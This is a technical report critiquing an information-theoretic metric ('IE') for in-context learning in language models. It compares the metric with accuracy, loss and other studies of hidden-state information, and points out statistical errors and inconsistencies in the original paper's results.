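At the seventh token, the estimate for GPT2-XL falls from 17.27 bits in normal text to 11.55 in shuffled text. Both values are possible, since they are below log₂ 300,000, or 18.19 bits. Interpreting the estimates as usable information could explain the drop.

Shuffling can't lower the entropy of complete sequences. If the new order of each text were known, the entropy would be unchanged, and not knowing the order can only add uncertainty. At the seventh position, one of the eight tokens is still missing, and shuffling changes which one. This can lower the entropy, but a standard inequality limits the loss to one eighth of the entropy, or at most 2.3 bits in a sample of this size. The estimate fell by 5.7 bits, so most of the drop must come from what the critic could extract or from how its training went.

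In normal text, the estimate in context is 6.9 bits higher than the estimate for the seventh token alone, compared with only 1.3 bits higher in shuffled text. Perhaps GPT2-XL brings more of the earlier text into the last hidden state when the words form a sentence, which makes states with the same last word but different contexts easier to tell apart. If so, this feature of how a trained model processes language could support a more modest version of the IE claim.

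But a higher estimate doesn't mean that the critic detects all the extra content. Ozair and colleagues explain that a network that only has to distinguish true pairs from random ones can succeed by using a few features. In video, for instance, it may rely on a few objects because they are enough to recognise the next frame. A critic could likewise separate normal sentences by a superficial feature of their hidden states that shuffling weakens.

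The values for four countries can't be explained as measures of information that is easy to extract. If the averages in MINE's formula are exact, no critic, weak or powerful, can give an estimate above the true mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy. An estimate of 52.28 bits for lists with 18.21 bits of entropy is therefore an error. The explanation also fails for the reported growth of IE with model size, which depends mainly on such values.

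To make the modest version testable, Chen and colleagues would have to state which critics count and use the same ones throughout. Each layer of their critic is half as wide as its input, so a model with longer hidden states gets a larger critic, and any comparison between models also compares different critics. They would need to score the critics on texts outside the training set, deal with the missing matches and report the spread over repeated runs. They would also have to show that estimates for normal text stay above those for shuffled text with other reasonable critics. The claim would then be that richer text makes the next hidden state easier for a certain type of network to recognise.

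They would also have to choose what the information is about. Xu and colleagues' definition lets Y be anything a researcher wants to predict. For "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the most relevant Y is the answer, "late", and the information would measure how well a predictor could read that answer from the final colon's hidden state. IE instead uses the colon's hidden state in the next layer as Y, and a network could match the two states perfectly using features unrelated to opposites.

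## Comparison with accuracy, exact match and loss

Accuracy, exact match and loss all compare a model's output with a known right answer, but IE doesn't. Chen and colleagues compare the four and conclude that IE has a semantic faithfulness "not found in other metrics". Their test favours any quantity that grows with the length of the text. They also treat loss as an alternative to mutual information, although a fall in loss can itself be a gain in mutual information about the answer.

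### What the three metrics measure

Suppose a model reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" and gives "late" a probability of 0.4, more than any other token. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answer is right. Accuracy is the share of right answers over many such prompts, so raising the probability of "late" to 0.9 would not increase it. Exact match is stricter for longer outputs because the whole output must be identical to the expected answer.

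Loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For this prompt it is 1.32 bits at a probability of 0.4 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. If the correct token had a probability of 0.4 and another token had 0.41, the answer would be wrong, but the loss would still be 1.32 bits. Unlike accuracy and exact match, loss is better when it is lower.

### The token-by-token test

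Chen and colleagues measured how IE and the other metrics change from one token to the next when GPT2-XL reads eight-token sequences from OpenOrca. They calculated each change as

change = (new value − old value) / new value

Only IE had a positive change at every token, which they take as evidence of its semantic faithfulness. They also praise its low variance.

But the number of tokens read so far also rises at every token, with no variance, and it has nothing to do with meaning. There was also no reason to expect the metrics that failed the test to pass it. Loss should fall when context helps, so a negative change is a good result. Accuracy at each token measures a separate prediction, and some tokens are harder to predict than others. In "The capital of France is Paris", a model can easily predict "of" and "Paris" but is unlikely to predict "France", so its accuracy will go up and down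 even if it understands the sentence better with every word.

Dividing by the new value adds a bias. If accuracy alternates between 20% and 30%, each rise counts as +33% and each fall as −50%, so the average change is about −8% even though accuracy has no trend. The change is undefined when the new value is zero, and accuracy on a single text is zero whenever the model gets the next token wrong.

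Chen and colleagues don't explain how they scored accuracy and exact match on running text. The two are the same for a single token, so either exact match must refer to something longer or the two curves should coincide. They also don't state whether they calculated the changes for each text or for the whole sample, which matters for comparing the variances. IE has no value for a single text, so its spread has to come from layers or repeated runs, while the spread in accuracy could come from differences between texts.

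Even the steady rise of IE depends on averaging. Chen and colleagues list the mutual information for OpenOrca in 11 layers of GPT2-XL, and in each layer it falls at least once between the first and eighth tokens.

### Accuracy with more demonstrations

A more informative comparison uses lists of up to seven items. Chen and colleagues had GPT2-XL continue lists of countries, animals or colours, and counted an output as correct if it fit the list's category and was not a repeat. They also tried four harder patterns. The Asia and Europe prompts list only countries from the named continent, the size prompts list animals from small to large, and the alphabet prompts sort items by first letter. IE is in bits, and the other columns are accuracies in percent.

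| Items | IE | Countries | Animals | Colours | Asia | Europe | Size | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 3.75 | 4.59 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 8.34 | 54.15 | 44.51 | 37.49 | 3.27 | 8.29 | 2.94 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 12.95 | 74.29 | 69.43 | 66.51 | 4.26 | 11.16 | 6.43 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 26.81 | 88.47 | 76.19 | 72.18 | 15.29 | 24.68 | 7.29 | 39.16 |
| 5 | 61.59 | 46.21 | 64.19 | 73.16 | 34.72 | 49.36 | 7.16 | 69.17 |
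| 6 | 82.49 | 21.59 | 36.14 | 46.95 | 84.53 | 89.38 | 26.46 | 54.91 |
| 7 | 71.52 | 22.68 | 33.54 | 38.49 | 79.16 | 89.51 | 34.19 | 18.67 |

IE and accuracy on countries rise together up to four items. Between four and six items, IE triples while accuracy on countries falls from 88.47% to 21.59% and accuracy on Asian countries rises from 15.29% to 84.53%. Over all seven rows, the correlation with IE, calculated here, is −0.28 for countries and 0.95 for Asian countries. Seven points are too few to establish either relationship, but they do show that we can't tell from a high IE whether the model will continue a list correctly. The paper gives only one series of IE values for all seven tasks and doesn't state which lists it describes, although lists of Asian countries are a different population and would have their own IE.

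Longer lists alone can't explain such a large fall in accuracy on countries. A model that picked at random from the 25 countries would still name a new one 76% of the time after six had been used.

The columns are also hard to reconcile with each other. GPT2-XL continues a list of six Asian countries correctly 84.53% of the time but a list of six countries of any kind only 21.59% of the time, which is odd because Asian countries also count as countries. The first row has a similar problem. A prompt with one European country, such as "France,", could appear in either the Europe test or the country test. The model names a European country after such prompts 3.75% of the time, yet its accuracy on countries is exactly 0.

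Both oddities would disappear if repeats counted as wrong in the country test but as right in the Asia and Europe tests. Chen and colleagues state the rule against repeats only for countries, animals and colours. If this guess is correct, some of the apparent success with Asian countries is the same failure as in the country column, because a model that keeps repeating a few Asian countries would score well. Publishing the outputs would show whether the guess is correct, and might also explain the second decimal place, since 1,000 outputs marked right or wrong can't give an accuracy of 54.15%.

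### Unstable IE and repeated answers

The standard deviation of IE is largest at six items. Accuracy on countries is also lower there than at any other length except a single item. Chen and colleagues link the two through what they call error repetition. In one example, GPT2-XL keeps writing "United States of America", and in another it cycles through Canada, Germany and the United States. They suggest that the model can't correct itself after an error, and that IE stagnates and fluctuates as a result.

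The model's repeated countries cannot cause the instability in the IE values. Those values describe hidden states in the lists that Chen and colleagues constructed, and the model produces the repeated countries after reading those lists. With causal attention, later output cannot change earlier hidden states. Some property of the long lists might cause both the instability and the errors, but the estimator is also known to become less stable as lists get longer, whatever the model's answers are.

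Accuracy is high on the other tasks with six items, at 84.53% for Asia and 89.38% for Europe, so unstable IE does not necessarily indicate errors. Chen and colleagues conjecture that long lists lead a model to infer more complex patterns, which are sometimes present and sometimes not. If so, instability can accompany either success or failure.

A better test would keep list length fixed. A researcher could collect six-country lists, half of which GPT2-XL follows by repeating a country and half by naming a new one, and estimate IE for each group. A difference would be evidence for the link with repetition, since length could not explain it.

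### Arithmetic and sudden jumps

Chen and colleagues also compared IE with exact match on eight arithmetic tasks, which cover addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with one-digit and two-digit numbers. Each prompt has two worked examples, such as "What is 1 plus 0? A: 1", followed by an unanswered question in the same form. The eight models range from the smallest GPT-2, with about 100 million weights, to GPT-NeoX, with about 20 billion. Performance improved at around 10 billion weights, and IE rose steeply between 1 and 10 billion.

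Only GPT-NeoX has more than 10 billion weights, so the improvement in performance depends heavily on one model. The eight models also come from several families with different training data. The IE values are averages over the first five tokens of each model's output. The answer to a one-digit addition takes up only one or two of these tokens, so most of the average comes from the text after the answer.

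The scale of Chen and colleagues' plot runs from 0 to 250, but three one-digit additions can form only a million different prompts, which carry at most about 20 bits of information. If the model always picks its most probable token, its output adds no information, so any value near the top of the scale is an overestimate. In a preprint of the paper, they acknowledged that only limited experiments connect IE with abilities that appear abruptly in larger models. The published version omits that sentence but still lists the lack of larger models as a limitation.

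An abrupt rise in exact match may come from the metric rather than the model. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is true of many sudden abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", whereas continuous metrics show smooth progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute similarly, with exact match jumping while loss follows a smooth curve.

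Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all five to be correct, so its expected value is p⁵.

| Probability per token | Loss per token (bits) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 77% |

The model improves steadily, but exact match barely changes and then jumps. This effect is weaker for one-digit sums because their answers are short, although accuracy can still jump when the right answer becomes more probable than the leading wrong one.

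Other researchers have found jumps that don't depend on exact match. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) had already considered this objection and scored three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, with metrics that give partial credit. The jump appeared under every metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at several stages of training on multiple-choice exams, replacing accuracy with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On both metrics, performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

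*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines copies of a model trained on addition from different random starts. To avoid a hard threshold, it scores each answer by its largest loss on any token. Like exact match, this continuous score is poor if even one token is badly wrong. The copies' scores still formed separate clusters instead of spreading evenly between good and bad.

The dispute therefore leaves Chen and colleagues without a clear result to compare IE with. IE contains no threshold for right answers, so the objection to exact match doesn't apply to it, but a steep rise in IE would still not by itself show emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They look instead for a simple mechanism inside the model that explains the ability and changes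 the behaviour when altered, and they note that researchers have yet to test most reported abilities this way.

### Loss as a measure of information

Loss is closely connected to Chen and colleagues' information measure, although they treat the two as competing measures. The mutual information between the context X and the next token Y is H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, its average loss is H(Y) when it predicts without the context and H(Y|X) when it predicts with it. Therefore

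information about the next token = loss without context − loss with context

As long as the entropy of the next token, H(Y), stays the same, every bit by which context lowers the loss is a bit of mutual information between the context and the next token. A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, without using all of the context. Its loss then falls by the amount of information its prediction carries about the next token, which may be less than the context contains.

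The identity gives a sensible result for the prompts about opposites. Suppose the answer is one of 16 equally common words, so the loss without context is 4 bits. A model that has learned the task can predict "late" with certainty when given "early:", so the loss is 0 and the context has provided 4 bits of information. If every answer in the population is a random choice from the 16, no context can lower the loss below 4 bits, so the context provides no information. However, exact IE at the final colon is 8 bits higher for the prompts with random answers.

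The difference is just as large for the country lists. The first four countries have 18.21 bits of entropy, but they only rule out four options for the fifth. This reduces the uncertainty about the fifth from log₂ 25 (4.64 bits) to log₂ 21 (4.39 bits), so the first four carry only 0.25 bits of information about it.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of in-context learning on this connection. A model that has minimised its loss in training predicts each token as well as the context allows, so its loss at each position equals the entropy of the next token given everything before it. In stationary text, where the statistics are the same at every position, this entropy never rises as the context gets longer. Riechers and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, measured as a reduction in loss, follows from training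 on next-token prediction and doesn't depend on the type of network. They restrict the claim to text like the training data.

They also show how the losses add up. Let hₗ be the entropy of the token at position l given the tokens before it, and h the level it approaches in a very long text. Then

Σ (hₗ − h) = I(past; future)

where the sum covers the positions in the past. The excess loss that a model has to pay before it has read enough context equals the mutual information between the text so far and the text to come.

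The identity applies to averages over a population, and loss can behave differently on one part of it. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of coin flips, each from a single coin whose bias varied between sequences. Suppose there are three equally common coins, which come up heads a quarter, half and three quarters of the time. By their formula, the average loss falls from 1 bit before the first flip to 0.98 bits after it. On the fair coin, the loss rises from 1 to 1.02 bits because a single flip makes the coin look biased. The loss then falls back towards 1 as more flips show that the coin is fair. A temporary rise in loss therefore doesn't mean the model has stopped learning from its context.

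The same caution applies to the OpenOrca sequences, which all begin at the start of a sentence. They therefore aren't stationary, and H(Y) varies by position. The fair comparison with IE would be the loss without context minus the loss with context at each position. Chen and colleagues report only the change in ordinary loss, which depends on both the benefit of the context and the difficulty of the next word.

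For longer texts, *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to measure how much information one half of a passage carries about the other. It compared the loss of the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion weights) on the second half with and without the first half as context. The difference equals the true mutual information plus an error that shrinks as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. In old books and Wikipedia articles, the mutual information grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens. If the power were 0.5, a passage four times as long would have twice as much mutual information.

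IE levels off after about six tokens of an ordinary sentence, so a plateau can't mean that further text adds nothing. L²M also cites a cautionary result from an earlier study, which used MINE and a similar method. That study estimated that the first 50 tokens of a text share more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the 150 tokens include the 50.

### Where the benefit of context comes from

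The identity needs correcting when a model's probabilities are wrong, and Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, provide an exact version. They split the average number of bits a context saves into three terms:

bits saved = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the mutual information between the right answer and what the model keeps from the context. Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the predictions the model would make without any context. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's prediction is than the best prediction possible from what it kept.

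For example, a model might have to predict the fifth country in a list. Before reading the list, it gives equal probability to 50 words, only 25 of which are countries, so its loss is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. After reading the first four countries, it gives equal probability to all 25 countries without ruling out the four it has seen, so its loss falls to log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. This 1-bit reduction equals 0.25 bits stored plus 1 bit of prior repair, minus 0.25 bits of decoding loss.

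A context that carries no information about the answer can still provide prior repair. Chlon and Huang use this to explain a finding by Min and colleagues that demonstrations with random labels often help. Random labels still show the model which labels are possible and what format to use. Accuracy and loss don't distinguish this benefit from learning the task, and neither does IE, which is calculated without the answer.

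Chlon and Huang also found that more context can make predictions worse. In one test, a network predicted whether points in space lay inside an object. Its loss near a small feature of the object was 4.99 bits per point. One patch of data showing the feature reduced the loss to about 0.05, while eight patches from elsewhere on the object raised it to 9.06. Extra data never reduces the information available, so the network must have kept less of it or used it less well.

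GPT2-XL's repeated countries may have a similar explanation. Its hidden states should identify which countries have appeared, because different prompts lead to different hidden states. The model could therefore have the information to avoid a repeat but fail to use it, which would be a decoding loss. A measure of how much information the hidden states contain wouldn't detect this failure, but loss on lists without repeats might. For ordinary GPT-2, Chlon and Huang estimate a decoding loss of at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, because fine-tuning the model on a text saved that many more bits than placing the text in its context.

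### What loss leaves out

Chen and colleagues are right that loss can't measure everything of interest. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) points out that loss is high on random text, which has no pattern to learn, and low on memorised text, which the model already knows. Neither case involves much learning from context, so the level of the loss doesn't show how much of that learning takes place.

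The PHi loss (for "prediction of hidden states") is a proposed measure of how unpredictable a model's hidden states are. An extra layer in the middle of the network compresses each hidden state into a code, and a small predictor predicts that code from the codes at earlier positions. The loss is the information in the new code that the prediction misses. Training penalises this information, so the layer learns to keep only what helps the model predict later tokens.

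In their main experiment, Herrmann and colleagues trained networks on four kinds of sequence:

- memorised strings of tokens
- output from a few automata, simple machines that generate tokens by fixed rules, which the network had seen in training
- output from a new automaton each time, whose rules the network had to infer from the prompt
- random tokens

Ordinary loss was low for the memorised material, intermediate for the new automata and highest for random tokens. PHi loss was high only for the new automata. Among these automata, PHi loss increased with the number of bits needed to describe the automaton, with a correlation of 0.37 after controlling for ordinary loss.

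IE hasn't been tested this way. Its exact value would probably fail such a test, because random tokens are the most varied and so give the highest mutual information between layers. The PHi loss avoids this problem by discarding variety that doesn't help with prediction. Herrmann and colleagues also checked it against a description length they could calculate independently. Chen and colleagues have no independent measure of semantic richness.

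The PHi loss rises when a random string appears twice, because the model has to store the first copy to predict the second, even though copying involves little computation. The extra layer can also make the model's predictions worse and can be unstable to train. To avoid these practical difficulties, *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) compares the full model's prediction with that of a shallow shortcut, typically a single layer. If the shortcut predicts almost as well, the rest of the model can't be contributing much. The divergence stayed low for copied strings as long as the shortcut received the latest token as input. Its correlation with the complexity of new automata was 0.52 after controlling for loss.

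For worked solutions to mathematics problems, the divergence increased slightly with problem difficulty (a correlation of 0.18), whereas loss decreased (−0.25). Low loss was still a better sign of a correct solution than low divergence. Given one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model, choosing the one with the lower loss picked the correct one 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.1% for choosing the one with the lower divergence. When the two criteria agreed, the choice was correct 80.4% of the time. According to a figure caption in the paper, correct solutions have a higher divergence, but these percentages and the main text support the opposite.

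In the earlier study, correct solutions by a Llama model tended to have a higher PHi loss. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues suggest that some models fail by oversimplifying and others by overcomplicating, so extra computation can be associated with correct solutions in one model and incorrect solutions in another.

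## Other measurements of what hidden states carry

Several groups have measured the information in hidden states without MINE. If in-context learning worked by accumulating information, their estimates should rise as a prompt gains demonstrations. The most direct test, on film reviews, found that entropy fell while accuracy rose. Other studies found rising information, but about something narrower than the whole prompt, such as the task or the answer.

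### Entropy at the end of a prompt

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated entropy with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code, in this case one made only of zeros and ones. One matrix turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 8,192 numbers, and a step function replaces each of these with 1 if it is at least zero and with 0 otherwise. A second matrix then rebuilds the hidden state. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt state, the entropy of the code and any correlation between its digits, which pushes the network to rebuild the state from as little information as possible.

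The entropy estimate is the sum of the entropies of the separate digits, which is too high if the digits depend on each other. The printed formula also leaves out the term for zeros, so it would give half a bit instead of 1 for a digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The omission is probably a slip, because the method gave the right values on artificial data.

For that test, Cho and colleagues built sets of 65,536 vectors, each from up to 512 independent fair digits. The estimates were accurate, although counting the different vectors in a sample of that size could never give more than 16 bits. The method can go higher because it assumes the data consist of independent yes-or-no features. The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved doesn't rule this out, since it applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption,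 and nobody knows how well real hidden states satisfy it.

Cho and colleagues then ran 262,144 texts from the Pile, a large text collection, through Llama 3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion weights. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and for each of 11 positions between the first token and the 1,024th. Entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off later, but every estimate was below 700 bits. They conclude that each layer has a limited bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it.

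Exact entropy can't level off like this, because different texts lead to different hidden states. The plateau must concern differences large enough for the autoencoder to reproduce. Earlier tokens may still leave traces too small for the autoencoder to reproduce, and perhaps too small for the model's later layers to use.

To study in-context learning, the same group built 262,144 prompts from SST-2 for each number of demonstrations (0, 1, 2, 4 and 8). They measured the entropy of the hidden state at the final colon, where the model answers "positive" or "negative". Entropy was lower with more demonstrations, even though the prompts were longer and the answers more accurate.

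The variety of the prompts can't explain this result, though it can explain the staircase in the country lists. Each extra review multiplies the number of possible prompts, so the exact entropy at the final colon rises. The estimate fell anyway, probably because of how the model arranges its hidden states. The main alternative explanation is that the autoencoders for longer prompts reproduced the hidden states less accurately and so missed more of the entropy.

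The result also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that IE rose with each demonstration on SST-2. If both studies ignored equally small differences, a fall in entropy would lower the maximum possible value of IE's macro term. But the studies used different models and prompt formats, so resolving the conflict would require running both estimators on the same hidden states.

### Demonstrations as a filter

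To explain the fall, an overlapping group of researchers (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that demonstrations help by removing information the task doesn't need. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". The hidden state at the colon contains information for both answers and many others. On this view, demonstrations suppress everything except the information for the intended task.

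To find that material, the researchers inserted a filter at the last position of prompts without demonstrations, which compresses the hidden state into a few numbers and then expands it back to full size. They trained only the filter, on 2,048 labelled examples, and prevented the last position from using earlier tokens in later layers. In Llama 3.2-1B, a filter that kept only 2 of the 2,048 dimensions greatly improved accuracy on SST-2.

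The filter removes information, but it also learns from correct answers, and its second half converts the sentiment into particular words. When the researchers retrained a finished filter to answer "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative", retraining only the second half gave 84% accuracy, while retraining only the first half gave 0%. The experiment is good evidence that the hidden state contains the sentiment in a simple form, but weaker evidence that deleting the rest would be enough to produce the answer.

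Cho and colleagues next looked for the same effect in ordinary prompts, using two ratios. Eccentricity is the share of the variance in a set of hidden states that lies along their most variable direction. Covariance flux is the share of the total variance that remains after the filter. In the later layers, covariance flux rose with the number of demonstrations and levelled off when accuracy did. Eccentricity on SST-2 fell at first, because the most variable direction initially had little to do with sentiment, and then rose to about 60%.

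Both ratios can rise even if nothing is removed. Suppose sentiment accounts for a variance of 1 in the hidden states and everything else for a variance of 9, so sentiment's share is 10%. The share rises to 50% if everything else shrinks to a variance of 1, but also if sentiment strengthens to a variance of 9. The falling entropy in the autoencoder study fits removal better than strengthening. Even so, "removal" can only mean that some differences become very small, since the hidden state still identifies the whole prompt.

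Accuracy varied widely with the type of prompt. The table gives percentages from Cho and colleagues, averaged over six classification tasks. They counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the model's entire vocabulary.

| Prompt | SST-2, Llama 3.2-1B | Average, Llama 3.2-1B | Average, Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 4.49 | 0.98 | 7.65 |
| With an instruction | 22.27 | 13.31 | 28.29 |
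| With an instruction that lists the labels | 48.83 | 24.09 | 24.32 |
| With 8 demonstrations | 87.40 | 71.03 | 77.64 |
| With 8 randomly labelled demonstrations | 77.44 | 64.31 | 61.07 |
| With 8 demonstrations, none with the right label | 15.14 | 14.53 | 21.66 |

A random choice between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time on SST-2, so an accuracy of 4.49% means the model rarely answers with either word. Much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from correcting this. Demonstrations with random labels reveal little beyond the format and the possible answers, yet they preserve about 90% of the average gain in the smaller model and 76% in the larger one. Chlon and Huang would call this correction prior repair.

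The amount of information removed doesn't track accuracy across these prompts. Instructions raised accuracy in the smaller model but hardly changed either ratio. Demonstrations without the right label produced higher eccentricity than ordinary ones but far lower accuracy. Cho and colleagues suggest that such demonstrations specify too narrow a task, so the model also suppresses information it needs. If this plausible explanation is right, accuracy depends on which information the model removes, and eccentricity measures only how much it removes.

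To test whether removal causes the improvement, the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. Each layer has several heads, which draw on other positions independently. The researchers switched off one head at a time and gave the name "denoising heads" to those that lowered covariance flux the most when switched off. The one they examined most closely drew mainly on the words of the query and largely ignored the demonstrations. Few denoising heads were also induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

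Switching off the denoising heads in Llama 3.2-1B reduced average accuracy with eight demonstrations from 71% to 55%, while switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 67%. When the demonstrations lacked the right label, accuracy fell from 14.5% to 1.1%, compared with 10.7% for random heads. Induction heads can't copy a label that isn't in the demonstrations, so the model has to rely on something else. In Llama 3-8B with ordinary demonstrations, the drop was smaller, from 78% to 72%, but the search for denoising heads covered only 7 of the model's 32 layers.

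These heads clearly matter for the answer, but perhaps for some reason other than removing information. Switching off a head deletes everything it contributes, so the effect on the answer could come from something else the head does. The researchers also selected the heads using a filter trained to produce right answers, so a head that adds evidence for the right answer could qualify.

Cho and colleagues themselves point out a limit of this account. In a task that pairs each country with its capital, no filter improved on the model's loss without demonstrations. A capital identifies its country, so the answer contains as much information as the query and there is nothing to discard. A filter did help when the task was to give a person's profession, since many people share the same profession. Opposites are more like capitals. If each word has its own opposite, "late" identifies "early", and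 removing information about the query can't explain how a model completes "hot: cold, tall: short, early:".

### Information about the prompt, the task and the answer

Entropy can fall while accuracy rises because entropy measures everything a hidden state carries about the prompt, while accuracy depends on what the state carries about the answer. Information about the task is a third quantity, and a small example constructed for this report shows how the three can change separately.

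In a simple example, there are 16 animals, four for each combination of size (large or small) and diet (meat or plants). Each prompt contains two labelled animals and a third without a label, as in "horse: large, weasel: small, lion:". The task is to label size in half the prompts and diet in the other half, and each animal is chosen independently and uniformly from the 16. The prompt has 13 bits of entropy, 1 for the task and 4 for each animal. The answer is one of four equally likely words, so it has 2 bits of entropy.

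The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between the final hidden state and each of the three quantities.

| Content of the final hidden state | Prompt | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last animal only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Task only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole prompt | 13 | 1 | 2 |

Without demonstrations, the hidden state can contain at most the last animal. "Lion" leaves two possible answers, "large" and "meat", so it provides 1 of the answer's 2 bits. If demonstrations lead the network to keep only the answer, information about the prompt falls from 4 bits to 2, while information about the task rises from 0 to 1 and information about the answer from 1 to 2. If the network instead keeps the whole prompt, information about the prompt rises to 13 bits, but the gains for task and answer are the same. A rise or fall in information about the prompt therefore doesn't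 show whether the demonstrations helped.

The bottom row describes exact mutual information in a real model, where the hidden state identifies the prompt. An estimator that ignores small differences can give values closer to one of the other rows. IE's macro term belongs with the first column of numbers because it measures all the information one hidden state shares with the next, including information unrelated to the task.

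### Recognising the task

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured information about the task directly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states and its own probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Every sequence comes from a single chain, which serves as the task, and the network has to predict the next state. With 64 equally common chains, the identity of the chain has log₂ 64 = 6 bits of entropy.

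Some of these networks solve the problem by recognising the chain. Their first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second layer's attention averages these codes into a "task vector". During training, the mutual information between the task vector and the chain's identity rose towards its maximum of log₂ K.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses this information. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted the next state with the first chain's probabilities. Task information therefore causally affects this network's predictions, which the rise in mutual information alone could not show.

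The information that identifies the chain is a tiny part of what a sequence contains. With Gibson and colleagues' settings, each state adds about 2.8 bits of entropy on average, so a sequence of 256 states has roughly 700 bits, by this report's calculation. If there are 64 possible chains, at most 6 of those bits identify which one produced the sequence. Total information could therefore change by hundreds of bits without affecting how well the network recognises its task.

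The measured rise took place during training, so it isn't evidence that each extra demonstration adds information about the task. A longer sequence should provide better evidence about the chain, but only until the chain is known with certainty. Further states would then add no information about the task, although they would still add entropy to the prompt.

Networks can also learn in context without recognising a stored task. Those trained on more than about 94 chains first developed a circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This circuit works on chains that never appeared in training, because it estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself. With further training, networks trained on fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains should switch to recognising those chains, while the rest should keep using the circuit. An explanation based on information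 about a stored task would therefore fit only some of these networks.

### Reading the answer from the middle layers

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much usable information each layer holds about the answer. Usable information is information that a limited predictor can extract. The data come from CounterFact, where the context provides a fact that may contradict what the model learned in training. In one example, the context supports "Google" but the model answers "Apple".

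They used the logit lens as their predictor. The last step of a model turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that step to hidden states from earlier layers. Usable information about the answer rose through a range of middle layers and then levelled off or fell. In Llama models, it was generally higher in some middle layers than in the last one. In the "Google" example, the right answer was the most probable token at layer 26 but not at the last layer.

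Exact information about the answer can't follow this pattern, because the hidden state identifies the whole prompt from the first layer's output onwards. The logit lens measures how closely a hidden state matches the form the model's last step requires. Since this measurement effectively allows only the lens as a predictor, a low value in an early layer might mean only that the answer is in a different form.

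If the middle layers hold a more readable answer, giving them more weight should help. Yuan and colleagues used 500 examples to find the best layer, then multiplied its hidden state by 5, which makes the contributions of later layers proportionally smaller. The share of exactly matching answers rose from 54.3% to 75.0% in Llama2-7B and from 57.7% to 73.9% in Llama3.1-8B. In Llama2-7B, nearly all of the gain came from facts that didn't agree with the model's existing knowledge, where exact matches rose from 42.5% to 69.6%. For facts that did agree, they rose only from 90.9% to 91.3%.

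Taking Llama2-7B's answer directly from the best layer and skipping the later ones gave 70.8% accuracy. This supports the same interpretation, because the later layers must often have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But the researchers chose the layer in these tests by its effect on accuracy, so the improvement doesn't show that usable information can identify the best layer. They also compared layers rather than numbers of demonstrations, and their contexts supplied the answer itself rather than examples of a task.

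### Context information in 47 models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compared whole models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They argue that training is a form of lossy compression. On this view, a good model keeps the information in a text that helps predict what comes next and drops the rest, much as an MP3 file omits sounds people can't hear.

Conklin and colleagues' estimator scales every hidden state to the same length and measures how similar its direction is to each of a set of random directions. It turns these similarities into probabilities and averages them over all the hidden states in a layer. The entropy of this average shows how widely the hidden states spread out. To get the mutual information with a label, such as the current token, they subtract from this entropy the average entropy among hidden states with the same label. The results are fractions of a maximum instead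 of bits. They claim only to compare models on the same sample of text, not to recover the true entropy.

They applied this to 47 models from six families, using 10,000 samples of web text, and compared the results with average scores on six benchmarks. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with performance, so better models tended to keep less of it. The correlation was only 0.08 for information about the next token, and 0.52 for the ratio of next-token to current-token information. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was how well the hidden states separated answers people preferred from answers they rejected, measured on a different data set. Across models, too, total information about the input predicts answer quality poorly.

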